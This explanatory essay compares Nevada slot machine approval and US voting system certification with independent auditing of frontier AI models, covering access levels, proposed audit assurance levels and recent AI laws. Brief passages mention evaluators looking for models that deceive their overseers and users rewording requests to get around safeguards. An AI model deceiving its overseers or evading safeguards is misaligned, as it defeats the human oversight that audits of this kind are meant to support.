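# What slot machine and voting machine certification can teach about auditing proprietary AI

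## How slot machines, voting machines and AI models are checked today

Slot machines and voting machines are computers, and the public usually may not read the software that runs them. This prevents people from seeing how a game arrives at a losing spin or how a scanner turns pen marks into vote totals. For decades, gambling regulators and election authorities have had outsiders examine the software on the public's behalf. The outsider is usually a private test laboratory, which checks the product against written rules and reports to a government body. That body then makes a formal decision about the product.

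Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, raise a similar difficulty. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the inner workings of their leading models secret, while many people depend on how those models behave. Outside testing of AI is only a few years old and has few fixed rules, so AI testers could learn from slot machine and voting machine testing, including its failures. Which lessons apply depends partly on how an AI model differs from an ordinary program, and explaining that difference requires a few terms.

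### Code, weights and access

Programmers write software as source code, which other programmers can read. One line in a slot game might tell the machine to pay ten credits if three cherries line up. Before the machine can run the game, a compiler translates the source code into a compiled program, a long sequence of numbers that the processor treats as instructions. A reviewer would struggle to find the cherry rule in those numbers, and would struggle more to notice that someone had changed the ten to a nine. Reviewers therefore ask for the source code. They also need some assurance that the program inside the machine was compiled from the source code they read.

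A hash gives part of that assurance. It is a short fingerprint that a standard procedure computes from a file, and in practice it changes if any part of the file changes. If a laboratory records the hash of the program it tested, an inspector can later compute the hash of the program in a casino's machine and compare the two without seeing the source code. A version that pays nine credits for the cherries would have a different hash from the version that pays ten. The comparison shows only whether the two files are identical, so an exact copy of a faulty program will pass.

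An AI model needs ordinary source code too, but a reviewer would learn little from that code about how the model behaves. The behaviour comes mostly from the model's weights, an enormous collection of numbers that training sets through repeated small adjustments. When someone asks for the capital of France, the model computes "Paris" by passing the question through those numbers, so there is no line reading "France: Paris" for a reviewer to find or correct. A reviewer can hash a file of weights like any other file, but nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads code.

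Someone who plays a slot machine ten thousand times and records every result has black-box access, which means they can only send inputs and see outputs. A technician who reads the game's source code, or feeds it a chosen value in place of a random number to see what it pays, has white-box access. The difference matters most for rare events. If a jackpot comes up once in ten million spins, the player has about a one in a thousand chance of seeing it, but the technician can trigger it at will. For an AI model, black-box access is roughly what a customer gets through a chat window, and white-box access includes being able to inspect the weights and experiment on them.

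### A slot machine game in Nevada

Nevada publishes its procedure in unusual detail in the Nevada Gaming Commission's *Regulation 14* (2026). The state's Gaming Control Board has the technical staff, and its Chair makes most decisions about individual machines. The Gaming Commission makes the regulations and decides cases the Board refers to it.

A manufacturer needs a licence before it can apply for approval of a new video slot game. The state is mainly concerned with the control program, which includes the random number generator (RNG) and the code that turns random numbers into symbols on the screen, decides whether the player has won, handles payment and keeps records. Artwork and sound are not part of the control program unless a player needs them to understand the game. The theoretical payback must be at least 75 percent for every bet the game offers. The game must also not change its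 behaviour based on how much money it has actually been keeping, a rule that would be very hard to enforce by watching people play.

The manufacturer takes the game to a private laboratory registered in Nevada. The two most often mentioned are Gaming Laboratories International (GLI), a worldwide network of laboratories, and BMM, a competitor that started in Australia. GLI's slot machine services include tests of the game, the platform it runs on, the RNG and the connections to a casino's other systems, according to *Casino & Slot Machine Software & System Testing*. For Nevada work, a laboratory must use test methods the Board has approved in advance and, unless the Chair agrees otherwise, its own employees. The manufacturer pays for the testing, which is an obvious conflict of interest.

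The Board can then do its own examination. The Chair may call in up to two working machines, and the Board's staff may dismantle them and destroy components in the process. The Board's laboratory then sends the manufacturer a report explaining how the machine works, without recommending for or against approval. The manufacturer has 15 business days to correct any errors in the explanation and to certify under penalty of perjury that it is right to the best of its knowledge. This step is useful because the manufacturer has to vouch for the examiners' understanding of the machine, and the Chair may revoke the approval if the machine turns out to work differently.

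Some games also go through a field test, in which customers play them in a licensed casino for up to 180 days. During that time, the manufacturer may not modify the game without written permission, and neither the manufacturer nor the casino may play it. A variant for novel designs, New Innovation Beta, runs for up to 270 days, and the casino must tell customers that the product is not final.

The Chair then approves or rejects the game, or sends it to the full Board, which makes a recommendation to the Commission. Each machine the manufacturer ships has a permanent serial number on its frame, and the manufacturer records who received it. Once the machine is on the casino floor, the operator must maintain it and may not change how it works. If a manufacturer learns that an approved machine no longer meets the rules, it must tell the Board within three business days.

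### Nevada's move to private laboratories

Until 2012, Nevada used state employees rather than private laboratories to do this testing, an arrangement few other governments had. In 2011 the state legislature passed Assembly Bill 279, which, according to the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Proposed Amendments to Regulation 14* (2012), mandated rules for registering and using independent laboratories. The rules took effect on 1 May 2012.

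The arguments for the change concerned staffing and business more than the quality of testing. According to a 2012 news report that BMM keeps on its site, the Board's chairman, Mark Lipparelli, told legislators that a private laboratory could add or cut staff as the number of new games rose and fell, while the legislature set the Board's budget only every two years. Delay does not seem to have been a serious problem, since Lipparelli also said that his staff usually approved new games within 30 days. Governor Brian Sandoval wanted to encourage innovation and help the state's economy. Lee Amaitis, who ran Cantor Gaming, expected laboratories to get a program approved in Nevada and then submit it to other jurisdictions that respected Nevada's standards.

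Travis Foley, a BMM executive who had previously been the Board's technology chief, told the Board that BMM expected to go from 30 employees in Las Vegas to 100 or more, partly because of the new rule. Lipparelli planned for the state's technical staff to "watch the watchdog" by writing standards and auditing the laboratories.

The state can still examine machines itself. The current regulation provides for a Board laboratory that can take machines apart, and gives the Board "immediate and unfettered access" to a registered laboratory's premises. In Nevada, private laboratories therefore test machines first, but the state makes the final decision.

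### A voting system on the federal route

The United States had no federal certification of voting equipment until Congress passed the Help America Vote Act in 2002. The act created the Election Assistance Commission (EAC) and made it responsible for setting standards, now the Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG), and arranging for laboratories to test equipment against them. The full programme began in January 2007. The EAC's *Certified Voting Systems* (2026) still describes state participation as voluntary, so each state can decide how much weight to give a federal certificate.

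Two federal bodies must vet a laboratory before it can test a voting system. According to the EAC's *Voting System Test Laboratory Program Manual* (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) evaluates candidates through its National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP). NVLAP reassesses a laboratory one year after its first accreditation and every two years after that. Passing NVLAP's evaluation is normally required for the EAC's approval, but it is not sufficient. Only the EAC can accredit a voting system laboratory, and only a vote of its commissioners can revoke that accreditation.

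Two laboratories now hold EAC accreditation: Pro V&V in Huntsville, Alabama, and SLI Compliance in Wheat Ridge, Colorado. In late November 2026, the EAC's *Voting Systems Under Test* (2026) listed eight systems at various stages of federal testing, four with each laboratory. SLI's NVLAP accreditation runs to 31 December 2026, according to NVLAP's *Scope of Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025:2017* (2025).

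SLI is also part of GLI, the slot machine laboratory. The EAC's *Certificate of Accreditation* (2025) and SLI's own reports describe it as a "Division of Gaming Laboratories International, LLC". One company therefore tests both gambling machines and voting machines, and owns one of the only two laboratories that can test a voting system for federal certification. There is some overlap among manufacturers as well. Unisyn, whose Optio system is among the eight, is a division of International Lottery and Totalizator.

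Verity Vanguard 1.0, a paper-based voting system made by the Texas company Hart InterCivic, shows how the route works. Voters mark ballots by hand or with a machine, and scanners read them. Other software designs the ballots and adds up the votes. Hart applied to the EAC and hired SLI as its laboratory. *Hart InterCivic Verity Vanguard 1.0 Voting System Test Report* (Santos, 2025) describes the testing, which ran from 14 May 2024 to 24 April 2025.

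SLI's staff read Hart's technical documents and reviewed the source code of every application that Hart had declared. Much of a modern voting system is ready-made, and Verity Vanguard runs on Microsoft Windows 10 with a Microsoft database. SLI had to confirm that such components were unmodified, or review whatever Hart had changed. SLI then tested the system with a trusted build, a version of the program compiled from the reviewed code under the laboratory's control, and attached a list of hashes to its report. The functional tests included simulated elections from start to finish, and the polling place scanner alone went through 245 test cases. A subcontractor ran the heat, vibration and electrical interference tests while someone from SLI watched.

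When SLI found a problem, it sent Hart a discrepancy report, Hart fixed the problem, and SLI tested again. For example, during a 104-hour continuous run, ballots that had passed through the machines many times began to smudge in the heat, and Hart had to service the scanners under SLI's supervision. Santos reports that Hart had corrected every deficiency by the end. The public can read that conclusion but not all the evidence for it, because the detailed results of the source code review are in an attachment marked proprietary.

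SLI recommended certification to the EAC, which made the final decision. SLI revised its report twice in May 2025 in response to the EAC's comments, and revised it again in June. The EAC approved the system in early July (the certificate is dated 3 July, but the EAC's public list gives 7 July). Hart InterCivic's Verity Vanguard was the first system from any manufacturer to pass VVSG 2.0, the newest federal standard. The EAC's *Certificate of Conformance* (2026) covers only that version of the system, and the accompanying text warns that federal certification does not replace state or local testing.

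So Hart still needed states to certify its Vanguard voting system. Washington was the first to approve it, and Douglas and Chelan counties were the first there to adopt it, according to Hart InterCivic's *Washington Sets National Benchmark with First Vanguard™ Certification and First County Adoptions*. Hart later announced that Texas had become the sixth state to certify it. Meanwhile, Hart kept changing the system, and in November 2026 the EAC accepted an application for version 1.2.

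A machine can be certified even if its source code is public. In September 2026, VotingWorks (2026), a nonprofit manufacturer, announced federal certification under VVSG 2.0 for a voting system whose source code anyone can read, the first open-source system to receive it. Most manufacturers choose to keep their code private, and the laboratories accommodate that choice.

### Who examines frontier AI models

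Frontier AI models have outside examiners but no comparable route to approval. In late 2026 the examiners include government bodies, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST, the agency that also evaluates voting laboratories. Among private organisations, the nonprofit METR measures how long and difficult a task AI agents can complete on their own, Apollo Research looks for models that deceive the people overseeing them, and several smaller groups specialise in areas such as cybersecurity or biology. Evaluators work mostly by agreement with the developer, which largely controls what they see, although some legal duties now apply to developers. They publish their findings or give them to the company, which may quote them in the document it releases with a new model. Nobody uses those findings to decide formally whether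 a particular version of a model meets a written standard. Some AI companies hold certificates for their management procedures, but these cover how the company works and would remain valid if it replaced its model.

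## What a certificate says and what it is measured against

Certification is a formal decision that a specific version of a product meets a written standard. For example, the EAC's decision that Verity Vanguard 1.0 met VVSG 2.0 did not cover version 1.1.

People use several other words for checking a product, often loosely. An evaluation is an attempt to find out what a product does or how well it does it, as when a laboratory measures how evenly a slot game's RNG spreads its numbers. If the regulator then decides that the game meets the state's rules, that decision is a certification, though Nevada calls it an approval. An inspection concerns a single machine, as when a state agent opens one on the casino floor to see whether it is still in its approved condition. An audit, which may end without a pass or fail, is an outside check of a company's claims, systems or practices, such as a search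 through a manufacturer's shipping records to confirm that it sold only approved games.

Because a certificate covers one version, even a tiny change can put a product outside it. Under Common Criteria, an international framework for certifying the security of IT products, a certificate for version 1.0 does not apply to version 1.0.1, according to *What happens when a certified product changes?*, a page from the Common Criteria Users Forum (CCUF). A certificate's meaning also depends on the standard used. A draft of the ISO/IEC standard behind Common Criteria warns buyers that an evaluation is meaningful only in the context of the security properties evaluated and the test methods used.

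The word "certified" alone doesn't tell a reader which standard a voting system met. Systems that the EAC certified under its 2005 and 2015 standards may stay in use unless state law requires otherwise, according to the EAC's *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines*. Two neighbouring counties could therefore both use federally certified scanners, one certified under the 2005 standard and the other under the 2021 standard.

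A certificate is also easy to overinterpret. Under the Nevada Gaming Commission's rules, approving a slot machine does not certify that it is safe. Organizations such as Underwriters Laboratories certify electrical safety separately. The payback rule lets a game keep up to a quarter of the money wagered, so an approved game can be a bad deal for the player. Meeting the technical rules does not guarantee approval either, since the Chair must also consider the state's public policy and can reject a game on that ground.

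### Proving a payback percentage

Under Nevada's 75 percent rule, a game's payback must be "mathematically demonstrable". Manufacturers demonstrate this on paper. *GLI Standards Composite Submission Requirements* (2016) requires them to submit percentage calculation sheets, the exact order of symbols on each reel and a list of what every winning combination pays.

A small game shows how the calculation works. It has three reels, each with ten equally likely stops. On each reel, one stop shows a jackpot symbol, two show cherries and seven show nothing of value. A play costs one credit. The reels can stop in 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 ways. One of those gives three jackpots, which pays 500 credits. Eight of them (2 × 2 × 2) give three cherries, which pays 50. Everything else pays nothing, so the average return on each credit is:

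(1/1,000 × 500) + (8/1,000 × 50) = 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9

The theoretical payback is 90 percent. A reviewer can list all 1,000 combinations and check the sum, so the result doesn't depend on luck. Real games have far more combinations, but a computer can check them the same way. If the manufacturer cut the jackpot from 500 credits to 480, the payback would fall to 88 percent, and the reviewer would notice immediately.

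Someone who could only play the game would have a much harder time. More than 99 percent of plays pay nothing, and the measured average jumps whenever a jackpot hits. The standard deviation measures how widely payouts spread around their average. The average squared payout is 500²/1,000 + 8 × 50²/1,000 = 270. Subtracting the square of the average payout (0.81) and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 16.4 credits per play.

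The uncertainty in a measured average, called the standard error, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of plays. After 10,000 plays the standard error is still 16 percentage points, so an honest 90 percent game could easily appear to pay 70 percent or 110 percent. A common rule of thumb is to take a difference seriously once it reaches two standard errors. For the gap between 90 and 88 percent to reach that threshold, the tester needs about 2.7 million plays, or roughly six months at one play every six seconds, day and night. Even then the tester has only about an even chance of catching the 88 percent game, because its measured average is as likely to land above 88 percent as below it.

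With white-box access, a few minutes of arithmetic replace half a year of uncertain black-box testing, because the game's designers chose the odds and wrote them down in a form that people can add up. The answer is still right only if the machine in the casino runs the same program, which a later section discusses, and every stop is equally likely.

Payback is harder to calculate when the player makes decisions. In video poker, someone who throws away good cards will get less back than an expert. GLI therefore asks manufacturers for any mathematical work showing the payback under the best possible strategy. Nevada also requires that each card appear as often as it would in the live game, or that the machine disclose the difference.

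### Testing the random numbers

Nevada defines randomness as "observed unpredictability and absence of pattern" in events that have definite probabilities. The word "observed" matters because a program can follow fixed instructions and still produce numbers that look random. GLI checks an RNG by reading its source code and running statistical tests on its output, then records exactly which software it tested.

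GLI illustrates its statistical testing with a game that draws five numbers from 1 to 49, with repeats allowed. It asks for a file of 51 million such draws, or 255 million numbers. If all 49 numbers are equally likely, each should appear about 5.2 million times, and chance alone would usually keep the count within about 4,500 of that. A generator that produced the number 7 a fifth of one percent too often would add about 10,000 extra sevens, which would stand out. Other tests can look for subtler patterns, such as a tendency for one number to follow another. GLI warns manufacturers that collecting this much data can take from hours to months, depending on how they have built the RNG.

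The RNG test examines outputs, as playing the game would, but white-box access makes it practical. The manufacturer supplies a tool that draws numbers directly from the RNG, so testers don't have to play the game to collect them. GLI also wants the tool's source code, because the test would be worthless if the tool used a better RNG than the game does.

The statistical tests would miss some serious faults. An RNG that started from the same point every time someone switched the machine on could pass them all, yet a player who had written down the results after one restart could predict the results after the next. A reviewer reading the code would have a good chance of spotting the fixed starting point. The EAC's *Chapter 1*, the introduction to an earlier draft of the voting guidelines, similarly held that black-box and white-box methods suit different things when testing voting software.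 That draft added a check of the program's logic to give more assurance that a system would count votes correctly.

GLI's conclusion applies only to the RNG whose files it has identified. If those files change, the conclusion lapses unless GLI examines the reasons for the change.

### From a principle to a test case

The voting standard covers much more than arithmetic, and parts of it begin as broad statements of purpose. Principle 5 of the EAC's *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines VVSG 2.0* (2021) is that all voters can use the system regardless of their abilities. Under that principle, guideline 5.1 calls for a consistent experience throughout the voting process, and two laboratories could easily disagree about whether a machine provides one.

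The next level down is a numbered requirement. Requirement 5.1-A covers voting methods and "interaction modes", the ways a voter can take in and mark a ballot, such as by screen or audio. For requirements that are open to interpretation, the EAC also writes test assertions so that every laboratory will reach the same pass or fail result. NIST describes these as measurable expressions that a laboratory must test to judge whether a system meets a requirement.

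The EAC's *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines Version 2.0 Test Assertions Version 1.1*, which the agency has since updated to version 1.4, lists 13 main assertions for Requirement 5.1-A. One covers ballot activation, the step that prepares the machine for a particular voter. If sighted voters can activate the ballot themselves, the system must have features that let blind voters do so too. A smart card with a tactile cue showing which way to insert it is one acceptable solution.

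A laboratory then needs a procedure, or test case. The Center for Civic Design (2020), which works on making elections easier to use, drafted one called "Accessible Ballot Activation" while the guidelines were still in preparation. The tester first works out what a voter has to do to start a session and activate the ballot, then repeats the method for each of five interaction modes. The test case covers nine requirements, including ones on privacy and headphone sockets. The *Handbook for VVSG 2.0 Usability and Accessibility Test Strategies* explains that the centre's test cases set out the tester's actions and the conditions for passing or failing. The broad principle has now become something a laboratory can observe, namely whether a blind voter can start voting without help.

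Turning a principle into tests inevitably loses some of it. NIST has pointed out that failing a voting test proves that a system does not meet a requirement, but passing shows only that the system succeeded under the conditions tested.

### Requirements that resist a pass mark

The EAC's *VVSG 2.0 Implementation Working Group Agenda* (2020) acknowledges that nobody can establish a voting machine's accuracy "without some uncertainty". The accuracy requirement it describes calls for a judgement based on how well the system recognises marks, how well it counts and reports them, and whether it meets the rest of the guidelines.

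The test assertions require each type of counting device to read at least 1,670,000 ballot positions (the places where a voter can make a mark) without error. That is a demanding test, but it has the same weakness as testing a slot machine by playing it, because a faulty machine can pass by chance. If errors are independent, a scanner that misreads one position in a million has about a 19 percent chance of passing, and one that misreads one in ten million has about an 85 percent chance.

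The manufacturer also decides what counts as a correct reading, because laboratories judge the scanner against the manufacturer's published description of a valid mark. A company could specify that only a filled oval is valid, and its scanner could then ignore every tick and still get a perfect score. But the company must document which marks are valid, invalid or ambiguous, so an election official can see the definition and object to it.

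Other assertions replace a quality that is hard to judge with a fact that is easy to check. Manufacturers must follow "credible" coding conventions, defined as conventions that at least two organisations outside the voting machine industry use. Under "Durability of paper", they must document the type of paper the system uses, and under "Prevent tampering with code", they must document how they protect the code. A laboratory can check that this last document exists without learning much about how well the protection works, although its other tests may reveal more. A laboratory's confirmation that a system conforms to the VVSG is the main requirement for federal certification, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Standards and Guidelines for Voting Systems*, so choices like these largely determine how much assurance the certificate provides.

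Security causes a different problem, because attackers can try things the test cases don't cover. The EAC (2026) told state officials in a winter presentation that federal law now requires penetration testing of voting systems, in which skilled people try to break in. If they fail, that is useful evidence, but its strength depends on how good they were, how long they had and what access they started with.

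### What a frontier model could be measured against

An AI standard would probably need something closer to penetration testing than to the payback calculation. Suppose a regulator required that the rate at which a model gives working instructions for a chemical weapon be below one in a million conversations. Nobody can currently calculate that rate from the model's weights in the way a reviewer calculates a payback percentage from the reels. (A later section covers what auditors can learn from weights.) Auditors would have to sample conversations, and three million randomly chosen ones without a failure would support the claim at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

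But the claim would hold only for conversations like the ones in the sample. A slot machine player cannot choose the next random number, while someone who wants chemical weapon instructions can keep rewording the request until it works. Video poker has a similar problem on a small scale, since its payback depends on how the player plays. A mathematician can work out the best video poker strategy because the deck has only 52 cards, but no one can work out the most effective request to an AI model.

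A standard could instead specify the effort behind the test, for example by requiring that experts with a certain level of access fail to obtain the instructions after 1,000 hours of trying. That would give different laboratories a definite pass mark that they could apply in much the same way. But passing would mean less over time, as people discovered new ways of getting around a model's safeguards.

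Such a standard would be hard to keep up to date at the pace of voting regulation. The EAC adopted VVSG 2.0 in February 2021, accredited the first laboratory to test against it in November 2022 and certified the first system in July 2025. An AI company may release several generations of models in that time. Version 2.1 was still under review as of October 2026, according to the manufacturer ES&S's *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

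### Grading confidence in an audit

A detailed proposal from January 2026 focuses mainly on auditing the company, with the model as one part of it. It defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors must have deep, secure access to non-public information. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social effects such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

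The proposal sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much confidence they can support.

| Level | Time and access | Example of a finding | What could still escape the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks, with black-box access to several versions of a model and some internal information | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Differences between documents and real practice, and anything the company deliberately hides |
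| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with deeper system access, internal records and staff interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with white-box access to all models and continuous monitoring | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment |
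| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks, including of hardware, that allow for active cheating | The company is respecting an agreed limit on computing power, even allowing for attempts at evasion | Entirely new methods of evasion, or hardware that someone compromised before delivery |

These levels grade the evidence rather than the company. An auditor could conclude at AAL-3 that a developer's safeguards are very poor, and the high level would mean only that the auditor was probably right. A voting system certificate can't report a poor result in this way, because a system that fails doesn't get one. It seems easy to mistake "AAL-3" for a safety rating, which would be a serious error.

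At AAL-1 the auditor takes much of what the company says on trust, and in some other industries the result would not count as an audit. The proposal recommends this level as the minimum for frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Its rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2 and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. It describes AAL-3 as very difficult at the time of writing and AAL-4 as infeasible. Slot machine laboratories, which have much less to examine, have had white-box access for decades. Under the proposal, AI auditors would not be expected to have it until AAL-3.

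### Certifying practices, and who writes the standard

An accurate finding about one model can mislead people about the risk, which is the argument for examining the whole company. A developer with a well-behaved public chatbot may also have a more capable internal model with permission to do much more, and a certificate for the chatbot would not cover it. The certificate also would not cover any added risk if the company connects the same model to new tools or loosens a filter, or if someone steals the weights and runs the model without the safeguards that the auditor tested.

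Company practices also tend to change more slowly than models. The proposal suggests reviewing governance and safety culture once or twice a year, while automated systems monitor the models' behaviour continuously. A certificate for how a company decides whether to release a model might therefore stay meaningful through several releases. Nevada already checks both company and product, since only a licensed manufacturer can apply for approval of a new machine.

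The main objection is that developers would end up writing their own standard. Leading AI companies publish safety policies that describe which dangers they will test for and how they will respond. An auditor can check whether a company follows its policy, but a company that has promised very little can pass easily. Such audits give companies a reason to make vaguer promises, because precise and ambitious ones increase the risk of failing.

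The proposal would have auditors draw on laws, international standards, industry practice and company policies, and choose their own test methods. But it acknowledges that no universally accepted criteria exist that are detailed enough. Until they do, auditors would have to settle many of the hard questions themselves, and two good auditors might reach different answers.

Voting machine manufacturers also write part of their own standard when they define a valid mark. This is tolerable because the definition must be public and because the EAC, not the manufacturer, decided that the scanner must read 1,670,000 positions without error. AI companies could similarly describe their own safeguards while an outside body decides which risks the safeguards must address and how much evidence is enough.

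Some of those outside minimums are beginning to appear in law, though unevenly. According to the proposal, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act fully cover information security, partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, and leave out social effects such as emotional dependence. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI fully covers the first three and partly covers social effects.

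## What obliges a company to submit its system

A company that never has to submit its product can ignore even an excellent standard. Companies that hand over secret code usually have one of three reasons. The law may require a licence, so they can't sell a product until the state approves it. A buyer may insist on an examined product, though the company can still sell unexamined ones to others. Or they may join a voluntary scheme because a certificate brings a benefit, such as customers' trust or a better position in a lawsuit.

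Nevada uses licensing to make slot machine companies submit their machines. Federal certification of voting machines is voluntary, and companies seek it mainly because some states require it before a machine can be purchased. Outside testing of frontier AI has also been mostly voluntary, though that is starting to change, and the newest laws don't closely match any of these arrangements.

### Nevada's power to say no

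Nevada's regulators can get a slot machine's source code without a court order because they can withhold approval until the manufacturer provides it. Under the Nevada Gaming Commission's rules, manufacturers and distributors need a licence, with some exceptions, and offering a machine for lease counts as distribution. Neither may supply a new model until the state approves it, and a casino may not let customers play an unapproved one outside a field test. A manufacturer that refuses to show its code loses sales until it complies, while the state loses very little.

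The rules also apply to people who never deal with the state directly. For example, a freelance programmer whom a manufacturer hires to write part of an RNG can work without a licence, but the Commission may require the freelancer to apply for a "finding of suitability", a decision on whether that person is fit to supply the industry. Failing to apply within 30 days is a ground for finding the freelancer unsuitable. If the Commission makes that finding, every licensed manufacturer must immediately stop working with the freelancer, and Nevada will approve no new machine containing the freelancer's code. Machines it has already approved can lose their approval if the same problem affects them.

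Manufacturers must be able, under their contracts, to drop any contractor who ignores the Board's requests for information. They must also keep records of which contractor wrote what, and have someone available who understands each machine and can answer the Chair's questions by the Chair's deadline.

Casinos have their own reasons to cooperate, since state law subjects anyone who operates an unapproved model to disciplinary action (Nevada Legislature, *Approval of gaming device or inter-casino linked system required*). The Board keeps a list of approved machines and may order a machine off the casino floor after suspending or revoking its approval.

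Nevada still requires approval for new machines but recently made it easier to obtain. New machines used to need approval from the Board and then a formal vote of the Commission. Assembly Bill 58, which took effect on 1 July 2025, lets the Board's chair approve them without that vote, as Vixio's *Regulatory Influencer* explains. The Commission amended its own regulation to match in February 2026. The change removes a step for routine products but leaves more decisions to one official.

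### How states give a voluntary scheme its force

The EAC has no comparable power over voting machines. A manufacturer can decline to apply for federal certification, and the EAC cannot stop a county from buying the uncertified system. State law can often prevent the purchase. Some states require an EAC certificate before a county may buy a system, others require only that a federally accredited laboratory has tested it or that it meets federal standards, and some rely on their own procedures.

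A manufacturer that wants to sell nationwide will therefore usually apply for certification, because designing and testing a separate product for the less demanding states would be expensive. Governments are also practically the only customers for voting machines, so a condition that most of them impose is nearly as binding as a licensing requirement.

The EAC can withdraw a certificate, which it calls decertification. Its certification manual gives three main grounds: the system does not meet the standard, the manufacturer changed it without following the rules, or the manufacturer broke the programme's procedures in a way that puts the system's compliance in doubt. The EAC first inquires informally into whether a complaint is credible and, if it is, opens a formal investigation. If the investigation confirms a problem, the EAC sends the manufacturer a notice of non-compliance, and the manufacturer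 can dispute the finding or fix the fault. The EAC decides whether to decertify the system only after this step, and the manufacturer can appeal the decision.

The EAC has seldom, if ever, taken a system through all of these steps. The chance to fix the fault gives most disputes an easier ending, and decertifying a widely used system shortly before an election could leave counties without equipment. (The EAC also faces political pressure, which a later section covers.)

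The direct consequences of decertification are milder than in Nevada. The manufacturer may no longer sell the system as federally certified, and the EAC removes it from the public list and informs election officials. But the EAC cannot order machines out of polling places. State law determines whether a county may keep using them.

### AI laws that stop at disclosure

Most AI laws so far require developers to assess their own risks and publish how they manage them, according to the law firm Cooley's briefing *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The leading American example is California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law also creates a channel for reporting serious incidents to the state, protects whistleblowers and sets a civil penalty for non-compliance, according to the California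 Governor's Office (2025).

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, give that auditor any material reasonably necessary and send the results to the state's Attorney General, according to *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill. The legislature removed that duty before passing SB 53. A developer must still disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, but it can comply by disclosing that none did.

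New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended after its passage and which takes effect on 1 January 2027, does not require audits either. It gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days under California's law, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

There is a reasonable case for requiring only disclosure. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that mandated transparency should come first because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Testing methods are also weak. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. If the law required companies to pass unreliable tests, the resulting certificates could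 mean little.

But disclosure leaves the public dependent on what the company chose to test and how honestly it described the results. False statements can bring penalties, but only if someone discovers they are false, which is hard without access to the system.

### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later. It applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. These thresholds closely follow California's.

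The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires that the auditor have access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job. The auditor then reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law, explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. It must also send the state summaries of its assessments of risks from models it uses only internally, by default every three months. Slot machine regulation has no real equivalent to this last requirement, because a game can't take players' money before it leaves the manufacturer.

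The duty is narrow. The auditor checks whether the company wrote, published and followed a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The company sets its own threshold for dangerous capabilities, so it could pass easily by promising little. Audits happen once a year, so a company could release several models between them, and the audit provisions do not let anyone block a release during an audit.

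A company that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The first figure is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for even the smallest company the law covers. The January 2026 proposal for AI Assurance Levels estimated that a single audit at its second level would cost about the same amount. A developer could in theory pay the fine instead of being audited, and the fine would do little to deter one that valued its secrets more than its reputation in Illinois. Open defiance seems unlikely at first, though, since it would attract terrible publicity and probably stricter laws, and both OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the bill.

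The crucial difference from Nevada is that when a company and the state disagree, an AI model stays on sale until the state wins its case, and even then the company may only have to pay a penalty. Nevada keeps a slot machine off the market until the manufacturer satisfies the regulator.

### The European Union can restrict a model

The EU's AI Act is closer to Nevada's approach, although it also lets companies release first. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and under its timetable the European Commission, the EU's executive, can enforce them from August 2026. The delays the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring.

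The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and to reduce the most serious risks. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. It does not generally require an outside evaluator.

A developer that signs the Code of Practice accompanying the EU AI Act agrees to have qualified outsiders evaluate its most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find suitable evaluators. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act, but it can try to show compliance in another way.

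The EU AI Act backs its code of practice with a power that no American state has yet given itself. The European Commission can evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if documents are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying or if it is investigating a serious risk. It can request access through the model's ordinary interface or by other technical means, including access to source code. The provision doesn't mention weights, so a demand for them would probably lead to a legal dispute over whether those other means include them.

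A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission can also restrict a model's availability or order its withdrawal from the market. It has to build a case first, whereas Nevada can decline to approve a machine. Still, a developer has a strong financial reason to answer the Commission's questions.

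### Licensing the people who do the checking

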